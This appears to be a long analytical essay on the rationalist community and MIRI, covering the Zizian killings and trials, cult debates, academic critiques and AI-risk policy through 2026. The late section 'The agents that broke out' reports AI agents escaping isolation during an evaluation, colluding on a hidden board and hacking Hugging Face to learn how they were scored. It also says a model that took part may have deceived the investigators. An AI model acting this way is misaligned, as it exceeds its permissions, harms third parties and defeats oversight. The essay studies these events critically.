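The most serious accusations concern people who had turned against the community. Jack LaSota, a transgender woman who blogged as Ziz, came to the Bay Area in the 2010s, took part in CFAR programmes and then fell out with CFAR and MIRI. Outsiders call the people around her Zizians. They were strict vegans, mostly young and good at mathematics or computing. They accused the two organisations of discriminating against transgender people, misusing donations and leaving animals out of their plans for Friendly AI.

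In November 2019, police arrested LaSota and three friends during a protest at an event in Sonoma County, VTDigger reported. The event was a reunion for CFAR workshop alumni.

LaSota also had her own version of the decision theory discussed at MIRI. That theory recommends ignoring blackmailers, but LaSota went much further, holding that one should meet any attempt at coercion with all the force one has. The argument depends on opponents foreseeing this response and backing down. A landlord who wants his rent, or a policeman at the side of a road, has usually made no such prediction, so the policy leads to a fight. Nobody has established in court that this idea led to any of the deaths.

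These began in Vallejo, California, where some of the group kept converted box trucks on land belonging to an elderly man named Curtis Lind. Courthouse News reported that, according to prosecutors, Suri Dao, Alex Leatham and Emma Borhanian were facing eviction. The charge is that they attacked Lind with knives and a samurai sword in November 2022. Lind survived. He shot Borhanian dead and wounded Leatham.

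At the end of that year, the parents of Michelle Zajko, another member, were shot dead at their home in Pennsylvania. On 17 January 2025, Lind was stabbed to death before he could testify. Three days later, border agents stopped a car in Vermont, and the shooting that followed killed an agent, David Maland, and one of the car's occupants, Felix Bauckholt. News reports link the group to six deaths, including those of two of its own members, Borhanian and Bauckholt.

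| Events | Accused | Main charges | Last reported position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Lind, 2022 | Dao and Leatham | Attempted murder of Lind, murder of Borhanian | Awaiting trial |
| Deaths of Zajko's parents, 2022 | Zajko | Murder | Charged in June 2026 |
| Death of Lind, 2025 | Maximilian Snyder | Murder | Awaiting trial |
| Death of Maland, 2025 | Teresa Youngblut | Murder, with a possible death sentence | Pleaded not guilty, no trial yet |
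| Arrests in Maryland, 2025 | LaSota | Having guns and ammunition while a fugitive (federal) | Pleaded not guilty, in custody |
| Arrests in Maryland, 2025 | LaSota, Zajko and Daniel Blank | Gun, drug and trespassing offences (state) | LaSota's and Blank's cases suspended |

Dao and Leatham were charged with Borhanian's murder, although Lind shot her. According to Courthouse News, prosecutors argue that the two were responsible for her death. California law allows such a charge when people provoke a victim into using deadly force and he kills one of them.

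Prosecutors have not charged LaSota over any of the deaths. Associated Press' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026) reported a prosecutor's statement that the Pennsylvania authorities do not believe Zajko acted alone. Zajko also faces a federal charge of lying to a gun dealer in Vermont. According to Associated Press' *Judge allows members of Zizians group to work together on defense* (2026), the gun she bought there killed Maland.

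None of these cases had gone to trial by February 2026, when The Independent's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* reviewed them, and no outlet has since reported a verdict. Both sides have caused delays. Leatham has repeatedly disrupted hearings. At one in February 2025, she chanted that it was "a show trial" meant to bring about the genocide of transgender people until the judge muted her. Open Vallejo's *how a california math genius spiraled into zizian ideology and violence* (2025), based on nearly 1,000 pages of court papers, also describes attempts to disqualify judges in the case about the 2019 protest. In Maryland, Zajko delayed a trial by dismissing her lawyer.

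In Vermont, Youngblut's lawyer complained in July 2026 that the government had given him only limited evidence after 18 months, and feared that officers might delete what they had recorded on their own phones (Vermont Business Magazine, *Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence*, 2026). He also questioned whether the officers' accounts of the shooting were accurate (Keays, *‘Substantial concerns’*, 2026). At the end of September, Judge Christina Reiss held the first hearing in more than a year. Keays reported in *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’* (2026) that she would now supervise the exchange of evidence and had set another hearing for 23 November.

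LaSota asked that month to represent herself in the federal gun case, and *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton, 2026) reports that she will. Her lawyer had estimated that a conviction would bring 15 to 21 months in prison, and she had already spent about 20 in custody. On 24 November the judge nevertheless refused to release her, finding her dangerous and likely to flee. *Judge denies trans death cult leader’s release* (Ngo) quotes the judge's order, though the outlet that published it is openly hostile to the group.

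### Is it a cult?

In 2025 Greg Epstein, who studies religion, told The New York Times that with so much money at stake on such an eccentric vision, the movement would not have to be much more "cult-y" to count as a cult. Plenty of companies also have a great deal of money and an eccentric vision. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton defined a cult more narrowly, as a group that uses coercive methods to change how its members think and has a charismatic leader whom they come to worship and who exploits them.

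The wider community fits Lifton's description poorly. Yudkowsky has had enormous influence over it, but he does not run members' lives. On average, members give even odds to an interpretation of quantum mechanics that he calls obvious, and nobody stopped his most popular colleagues from leaving LessWrong to start their own blogs. People who disliked the site could stop reading it, but leaving was much harder for someone in Berkeley who had found both a job and a home through the community. Some of the small groups within the community come closer to the description. Read (2025), in *The Zizians and the Rationalist death cults*, asked why rationalism had been a breeding ground for so many of them.

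Ozy Brennan, a writer in the community, interviewed former members of such groups for a 2025 essay in the magazine Asterisk, "Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?" Brennan thought the Sequences seemed to promise an art of thinking that would make readers brilliant, successful and able to help save the world, but could not deliver it. Readers who learned the art and remained much the same were then receptive to anyone who claimed to have the real version. In the groups that went wrong, Brennan found, members tended to depend on one another for housing and work and to spend many hours analyzing each other's psychology. Groups whose work had to succeed in the outside world did better, because they could see from the results when they were mistaken.

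### Four explanations

One explanation is that people who believe everyone may die within ten years can come to see sleep, savings and other people's feelings as luxuries. Salamon described a mild version of this when she admitted that fear had narrowed how she judged CFAR's guests.

Another is that the community taught people to trust arguments with strange conclusions. If an argument has ten independent steps and each seems 90% likely to be right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Most people protect themselves from such arguments by refusing to do anything shocking, however good the reasoning sounds. Yudkowsky did the same when he declined to pay Pascal's mugger. People who learn to see this refusal as cowardice or bias lose a useful safeguard.

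A third possibility is that the beliefs hardly matter, and that any small group can go wrong if its members live together, see few outsiders and keep examining one another's characters. Synanon turned violent without any theory of AI. It began in California in 1958 as a programme for drug addicts, and its main practice was a session in which members attacked each other's faults. Twenty years later, two members put a rattlesnake in the letterbox of a lawyer who had sued the group.

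The community may have attracted people who were already at risk. It was kind to odd and lonely people, and many arrived young, far from their families and with no other friends in the city.

These explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different predictions. If the emergency is the main cause, there should be many more such groups now, because millions of people have come to worry about AI since 2022. The best-known cases all took shape before then, which is some evidence against this explanation, though new groups can take years to come to light. If trust in strange arguments is to blame, trouble should appear wherever people read the ideas, including among the majority of LessWrong's readers, who live far from Berkeley. If shared houses and jobs are to blame, trouble should be concentrated in Berkeley, and rationalist groups should do no worse than equally close-knit groups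 of meditators or political activists. If the community attracted vulnerable people, their difficulties should usually have started before they joined.

The public evidence so far best fits the third explanation, because the known groups formed mainly among people who lived close together in and around the Bay Area. But journalists have also investigated that area most closely. The case of the Zizians suggests that the causes can combine, since the group had the isolation typical of such groups and an unusual way of reasoning about threats.

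It is also unclear whether the community has produced an unusual number of such groups. Alexander warned about this kind of evidence in a 2015 essay, noting that America has enough cardiologists for anyone to fill an article with their crimes. If the community had 10,000 members for ten years, and they killed people at the American average of about six per 100,000 a year, one would expect six killings. Prosecutors suspect members of the Zizians of four. This comparison makes the community look better than it should, because well-off graduates commit far fewer murders than average. Still, the four killings are linked to one circle of perhaps a dozen people, so they are evidence mainly about that circle rather than the rest of the community. Learning whether rationalists are especially prone to forming cults would require choosing several comparable communities in advance and counting the controlling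 groups in each, which nobody has done.

### What scholars have objected to

Academic critics have focused more on the community's ideas and influence than on its crimes. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published the best-known critique in the journal First Monday in 2024. They use the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping schools of thought: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism (roughly, the hope of spreading through space and merging with machines), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, which gives great weight to people in the far future.

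Gebru and Torres trace the bundle to the eugenics movement of the early twentieth century. Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism", was also president of the British Eugenics Society. They think the wish to build a superior mind continues the earlier wish to breed better people. They also think talk of paradise or extinction draws attention away from harm that AI companies do today, such as exploiting the workers who label their data. They argue that nobody can properly test a machine meant to do everything, because nobody can specify what it is for, and they want engineers to build systems for particular tasks instead.

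The Institute's history supports part of this. Its founders met on an extropian mailing list, and Yudkowsky once wrote principles for "Singularitarians". But an idea with disreputable origins can still be true, and modern statistics also owes a good deal to eugenicists. Brennan objected in another Asterisk essay that the acronym groups together people who want opposite things. Some of its supposed members are racing to build superintelligence, while MIRI wants governments to forbid it. The engineering argument does not depend on the acronym, and it is close to what Yudkowsky and Karnofsky each said about a machine that nobody can safely test. Gebru and Torres conclude that engineers should not try to build one, and MIRI agrees with them on that point.

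In the same issue of the journal, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues made a narrower argument that is harder to answer. They studied how the field of AI safety produces knowledge through web forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions. They concluded that building the community and producing the research reinforce each other. A student reads a forum, an adviser from the same movement suggests a career, a donor from the movement pays for it, and the student's work appears on the forum, where the next student reads it. People who have gone through this process then take jobs in companies, universities and government.

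Every academic discipline recruits students who find its questions interesting, so recruiting this way does not prove that the movement's conclusions are wrong. But a physics paper usually has to get past independent referees who can reject it, whereas much of MIRI's best-known writing appeared on sites its supporters ran, and readers there voted on it. There were some outside checks, such as Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI's mathematics. Since then, AI safety research has also grown at large universities and government institutes, where more of the readers have no ties to the movement.

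### The scrutiny of autumn 2026

These questions reached a much larger public in the autumn of 2026, after the AI researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and his thread about the danger of AI set off a political uproar. The Wall Street Journal reported that he had spent formative years in London's rationalist circles. A columnist at Talking Points Memo, who had never paid much attention to effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism ("ERL"), found it troubling that so many of the people warning about AI came from these movements. The columnist called the popular versions of their ideas absurd, but added, "we can't go from ERL is absurd to AI is fine."

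Zvi Mowshowitz complained in October on his blog, thezvi, that opponents were trying to stop the shift in opinion with personal attacks on anyone connected with AI safety, mainly effective altruists. Others in the movement thought some of the criticism was deserved. In her debate with Shapira that month, Holly Elmore of PauseAI US argued that Yudkowsky's public behaviour was driving away the people her campaign needed to reach. Shapira thought she was asking too much of the man who had laid the movement's foundations, and feared that it was becoming a "circular firing squad". They agreed that attacks on the movement's character were much less effective now that most Americans were worried about AI too.

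The character of the people making an argument is irrelevant if anyone can check it. Omohundro's point that a chess-playing robot might resist being switched off is equally good or bad whoever makes it. Character matters more when the public has to take somebody's word. Suppose you think there is a 1% chance that a danger is real, and that an expert is three times as likely to warn about it if it is real than if it isn't. If five experts warn you and they reached their views independently, the odds multiply by 3⁵, or 243, and your estimate should rise to about 71%. If all five learned it from the same essays and have been repeating it to one another since, their warnings may count for little more than one, and your estimate should rise only to about 3%.

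Insularity hurt the community's own cause, because each new member who came through the Sequences added less evidence than the last that its warnings about AI were right. The warnings that should count for most come from people who reached their views another way. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for their work on deep learning, had spent decades outside the rationalist community before they began to warn in 2023 that AI might escape human control.

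## 2023 to 2026: the campaign to stop superintelligence and how the early claims have fared

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, Bengio, Elon Musk and more than a thousand others signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for six months. Yudkowsky did not sign, because he thought the letter asked for too little. In an article for Time a week later, he called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He wanted governments to shut down the big clusters of AI chips, track every chip sold, and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He thought they should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs.

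Critics accused Yudkowsky of calling for violence, and he answered that he meant states enforcing a treaty. A ban that nobody enforces would not last, so the need for enforcement follows from the rest of the proposal. Risking nuclear war makes sense only to someone who, like Yudkowsky, is nearly certain that the training run would kill everyone. Someone who put the chance at 5% would have to think much harder about whether to take that risk.

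In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), chief executive Malo Bourgon made it official that MIRI would now put policy and public communication ahead of alignment research. MIRI hired a communications team and set up another team to study how governments could stop the development of superintelligence. One reader welcomed the change but wondered whether people hired for their technical skill and their hope of solving alignment could adapt to the new work.

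In 2025 that governance team published a research agenda centred on what MIRI calls an "off switch", meaning the laws, inspections and chip controls that governments would need to halt dangerous AI development quickly. Governments could prepare these before deciding whether to use them. The team also drafted an international agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training run at about 2 × 10²⁵, twenty times the limit. Countries would also move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into monitored buildings. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second, so 16 of them running at half that speed would need about four years to reach the limit. Anyone cheating with a cluster small enough to hide would therefore make little progress.

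Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing, which would weaken the limit. If the amount needed halved every year, somebody could train a model as capable as GPT-4 within the limit in a little over four years. The draft therefore also restricts some research, but inspectors would find that much harder to monitor than chips.

### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

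Yudkowsky and Soares published their case for a general audience in September 2025. The title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is also its thesis, provided that the builders use anything like current methods. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Companies grow AI systems rather than design them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system does well on its tasks, and nobody can read its goals from the numbers.
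2. A system trained to succeed at hard problems will come to act as if it wants things, because solving them takes persistence and finding ways round obstacles.
3. It will probably not want what its trainers intended. Evolution gave humans a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy, and humans invented sweeteners that supply none.
4. A superintelligence with such goals would take the resources people need, and people would lose any fight over them.
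5. Nobody gets a second try, so governments must prevent the first.

The first step is the main addition since 2008, when the Institute still mostly imagined programmers writing an AI's goals and getting them wrong. The intelligence explosion has also become less prominent. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), MIRI's free introduction, written independently of the book, begins with the claim that AI progress has no ceiling at the human level. Its example is Go programs, which went in a year from never beating a human professional to never losing to one. Machines could therefore overtake people without runaway self-improvement, which makes the argument less vulnerable to Hanson's objections.

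The book reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list. According to MIRI (2025), its backers included Bengio, the economist Ben Bernanke, Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon, and journalists either called it a must-read or dismissed it. Aaronson, the computer scientist who had found Yudkowsky overconfident about quantum mechanics, wrote in a post named after the book that he had failed to see as far ahead as its authors. He told his readers to change their minds too.

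William MacAskill, the philosopher who had criticised functional decision theory, made two of the best objections. He argued that AI developers can test a model, look inside it and train it again, whereas evolution could not inspect its creatures or change course when they began to want the wrong things. He also thought the book treats imperfect alignment as if it were catastrophic misalignment. Clara Collier, editor of the magazine Asterisk, objected that the book's argument still depends on a sudden jump in ability. Without one, developers could learn from failures in weaker systems and would have more than one try. The middle of the book, which Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* calls a science-fiction story, does describe a system that becomes far more capable in a single run.

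Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that a method that works on a weak system may fail on one strong enough to deceive its testers. That is a reason for serious worry, but it falls well short of justifying the certainty in their book's title. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) takes a similar view. The AAUP-NC Critical AI Policy Project's *We Can Totally Just Unplug It, and Also We Should* (2026) rejects the argument at a much earlier step, because it considers general intelligence a fiction. That objection has the same weakness as Pinker's objection to treating intelligence as a single quantity.

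### "Pace the frontier"

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement with 1,386 signatures. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing the automation of AI research. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, added a comment about "the coming intelligence explosion", using the term Good had introduced in 1965.

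Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September. That month Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work there and once worked at MIRI, wrote that the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was above 10% (quoted in Wennerberg, 2026, *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*). On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". Within nine hours the heads of the other three leading laboratories had backed a slower pace (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

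Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek agreements with authoritarian states. According to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*, he had seen little sense in slowing down in 2023 because models were then too weak to show how dangerous models would behave. He now thought an extra year or two could reduce the risk substantially.

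Amodei's proposal is much less than MIRI wants. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) quotes his hope of slowing progress from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit the evaluators without waiting for others, but limits on progress need either a deal among competitors or a law, and President Trump opposed a slowdown. Musk endorsed the essay but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold back what they developed, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had already complained that the discussion was "so filled with doom" (Semafor's *OpenAI, Anthropic back calls for US to pace tech development*).

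By early December Amodei had published a second essay, with a five-part plan for legislation. According to thezvi, OpenAI had suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A limit on progress needs a measure like this, but companies would have a strong reason to improve their models in ways it does not capture.

### The march and the money

MIRI wants to hold a march in Washington for a treaty banning superintelligence, but only if 100,000 people pledge to come. *March to Stop Superintelligence*, on the book's website, says that a small march can send the wrong message. Astral Codex Ten calls the pledge an assurance contract, a promise that binds nobody until enough others have made it. The arrangement removes the risk of turning up almost alone, but people still have to hear about the march and agree with its message. In *Conditional Kickstarter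 for the "Don't Build It" March*, one person who had signed despite disagreeing with the book feared that its slogan would put off others who simply opposed building superintelligence.

A few politicians now ask for much the same thing. In November, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, called for a ban on superintelligence, as Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported.

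At the end of 2025 MIRI had about seven full-time communications staff, including Yudkowsky and Soares. It also had a governance team and did a small amount of alignment research. It had spent about $7.1 million that year and expected to have $10 million left. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) lists $3.4 million from that winter's appeal, $2.9 million from an anonymous donor, and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Together with MIRI's reserves, these donations would pay for about three years at the $8 million it planned to spend in 2026. Moskovitz is also the main source of Open Philanthropy's money and was an early investor in Anthropic, a company building the advanced AI that MIRI campaigns to stop.

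### What the companies took from the Institute

The founders of the leading laboratories knew these arguments before they started. Shane Legg of DeepMind told a LessWrong interviewer in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century. Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014 and co-founded OpenAI the next year. Sam Altman had written to him that almost certainly nothing could stop people from building AI, so it would be good if somebody other than Google did it first. Amodei and several colleagues later left OpenAI to start Anthropic, which they meant to be more careful. Jaan Tallinn, who had become worried about AI after reading Yudkowsky and also gave money to MIRI, led Anthropic's first large investment round.

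In February 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate general AI. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, helped DeepMind get funded, and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing, but critics of the Institute make the same charge seriously.

One reply is that the Institute contributed almost nothing to the technology. Modern AI came from graphics chips, a breakthrough in image recognition by Hinton's group in 2012, and the transformer, a network design that Google published in 2017. Google would have pursued the technology without Yudkowsky. Another reply is that the founders ignored the warning. Yudkowsky wrote in 2021 that the launch of OpenAI had destroyed a growing spirit of cooperation by turning the problem into a contest over who would own the technology.

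The first reply is reasonable, and suggests that the Institute brought powerful AI forward by a few years at most. But if Amodei is right that a year or two could make a large difference, even a small acceleration was harmful. The second reply is weaker, because the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had followed the Institute's example. In 2004 Yudkowsky argued that a careful team had to build superintelligence before careless ones did. Each founder could reason that way about their rivals, and this led to a race. But the Institute also helped persuade people like Hubinger to work on safety inside the companies, and nobody knows how the race would have gone without them.

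### Has intelligence exploded?

In 2008 Yudkowsky expected one project to pull ahead of the rest of the world within weeks or less. So far nothing like that has happened. GPT-3, released in 2020, often failed at simple arithmetic, and by 2026 AI was helping to solve mathematical problems that had been open for generations. That progress was quick, but six years gave several companies time to stay close to one another and outsiders time to study each generation of models, which is nearer to what Hanson expected.

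However, the feedback loop has started. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on benchmarks at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Its best guess was that AI's help in research accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, as Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. On that estimate, the models would have improved at about 1.2 times the earlier rate without that help.

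METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but that the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI speeding up research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to rely on METR's judgment.

Employees using Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, yet the pace of progress has only doubled. They may be exaggerating, or parts of the work may not have sped up. Suppose AI does 55 days' worth of a 100-day project 12 times faster. The project then takes about 50 days, and even if AI did its share instantly, the other 45 days would remain. Hanson and Pinker had this kind of limit in mind. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck serious enough to stop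 further acceleration, though AI would have to take over some of the remaining 45 days' work for the acceleration to continue.

The results surprised people who study the subject. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Christiano, who in 2022 expected gradual progress, now thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause (thezvi, *Quickly, There's No Time*).

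CFAR co-founder Michael "Valentine" Smith had proposed a test for such alarm in *Consider chilling out in 2028* (Valentine, 2025). He suggested that people reconsider their focus on doom if things in 2028 still felt much as they had in mid-2025, with superintelligence seemingly imminent. Things already feel very different, but a doubled rate of progress is compatible with either side of the 2008 debate.

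### Do language models understand what people value?

In 2007 Yudkowsky illustrated the complexity of value with an imaginary device that gets your mother out of a burning building by blowing the building up. A modern language model would immediately identify this as an outcome you didn't want. In October 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued on LessWrong that MIRI should admit it had been wrong to treat specifying human values as a central difficulty. He said GPT-4 could already judge outcomes about as well as an ordinary person, so a programmer could, in effect, use its judgments as the specification.

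Yudkowsky and Bensinger replied that they had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values but had doubted that anyone could make it care about them. The older writings support this in part, since the orthogonality thesis implies that a mind can know what people want and be indifferent to it. But Barnett's point was that people now have a usable statement of their values before superintelligence arrives, which the Institute's early work gave little reason to expect. He was not accusing Yudkowsky and Bensinger of predicting that machines would be ignorant of those values.

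Whether such a statement is good enough depends on how hard a system searches for mistakes in it. Suppose a model that judges plans mistakenly approves one in a thousand harmful ones. That may be acceptable if a person shows it ten plans, but a machine that tried a million harmful plans would find about a thousand that passed. Language models disprove the idea that someone must write out human values in full, but they do not show that a powerful optimiser can safely aim at a model's approval.

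Another experiment gives some reason for hope. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave malicious answers on unrelated subjects, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. Yudkowsky said he would not have predicted this and called it possibly the best AI news of the year so far. If bad behaviour can spread from one area to others, good behaviour may spread too, and developers might not need to teach each good quality separately.

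### The agents that broke out

During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's agents behaved similarly to Omohundro's imaginary chess robot. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a message board they were not supposed to have. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack, according to Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think*. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation calculated their scores. Nobody had asked them to break into another company, but information and access were useful for passing the test.

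That is instrumental convergence in its basic form. thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, called the events "exactly what has been predicted". Some agents sacrificed themselves for what they called the swarm, which is consistent with the theory even though it is known for predicting self-preservation. The chess robot values its survival only because nobody else will play its games. When other agents are working on the same task, an agent does not need to survive for the work to continue.

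The incident is weaker evidence about machines in general. Training had rewarded these agents for passing tests, so they may have learned a habit of cheating rather than worked out from first principles that access is useful. They had also learned from human writing, which includes many stories about AIs that escape. OpenAI restricted the investigators to one week of the two-month episode (The Indian Express, *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*). Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that they relied on a model that had taken part in the hacking to search the records, and could not rule out that it had deceived them. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, felt that the incident was more than halfway to a full AI takeover.

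Omohundro had said the drives would appear unless someone counteracted them, and developers are trying to do so. After the break-in, OpenAI said it had slowed some research and was strengthening its security and monitoring, according to Mother Jones.

Such measures would have to work almost every time, because companies run so many agents. Even if only 3% of 1,200 agents broke the rules, that would be 36 agents, and at OpenAI the agents passed on what they found. Tests may also miss the problem, because models sometimes write that they might be in a test and may behave better when they do.

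### A route the Institute did not expect

The Institute was most clearly wrong about how people would build AI. In 2001 it was designing a programming language for a seed AI that would understand and rewrite its own code. Yudkowsky scorned neural networks in those years, and MIRI's mathematics of the 2010s mostly concerned agents that reason by proof. Today's systems are very large neural networks trained on human writing, and neither they nor their makers can read their workings as they could read a program's code. In a 2023 interview Yudkowsky admitted that GPT-4 was smarter than he had expected such methods to produce.

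The mistake affects the other claims. The mechanisms in *Creating Friendly AI* relied on programmers labelling an AI's goals and explaining where they came from, but a trained network has no obvious place for such labels. Because training needs so much computing power, progress has come from wealthy companies rather than a small team with a brilliant design. The need for computing power also made a treaty more practical, because governments can find and count large data centres.

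In 2006, the Institute's story about a network that learned to recognise the weather instead of tanks was a side point. The worry behind it is more pressing now, because every leading system is a trained network and no one can be sure what these systems have learned.

### How likely is disaster?

The claim that superintelligence would be disastrous by default remains untested because nobody has built one. Soares puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years above 50%, and has stopped saving for retirement (IBTimes UK, *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity*). In *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, he says it is now a mainstream view among AI researchers that rushing to build superintelligence carries at least a 10% chance of that outcome. A study of 89 superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction)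 and other experts produced a much lower estimate of 0.38% by the end of the century.

The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, but says such a wide range of estimates mainly shows that people are "clueless" (The Irish Times, *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030*, 2026). The superforecasters made their low estimate in 2022, before ChatGPT. In the same project they gave only a 2.3% chance that AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. They badly underestimated how fast AI would improve, though this does not show that they underestimated how dangerous it would be.

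In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026), by contrast, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but at a pace set mostly by how fast people and organisations change. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as proving a theorem, and open-ended ones. METR's estimate of doubled progress is compatible with this, because it applies to skills that researchers can easily measure.

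MIRI would reply that hacking and AI research are among the fastest-improving skills, and that a machine good enough at them would not need to wait for organisations to adopt it. The OpenAI agents acted without Hugging Face's permission. Kapoor and his colleagues would put more effort into reforming institutions and making society harder to damage, which they consider the most neglected defence against AI. Such work would help against agents like those of July 2026, but it would make little difference if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about superintelligence.
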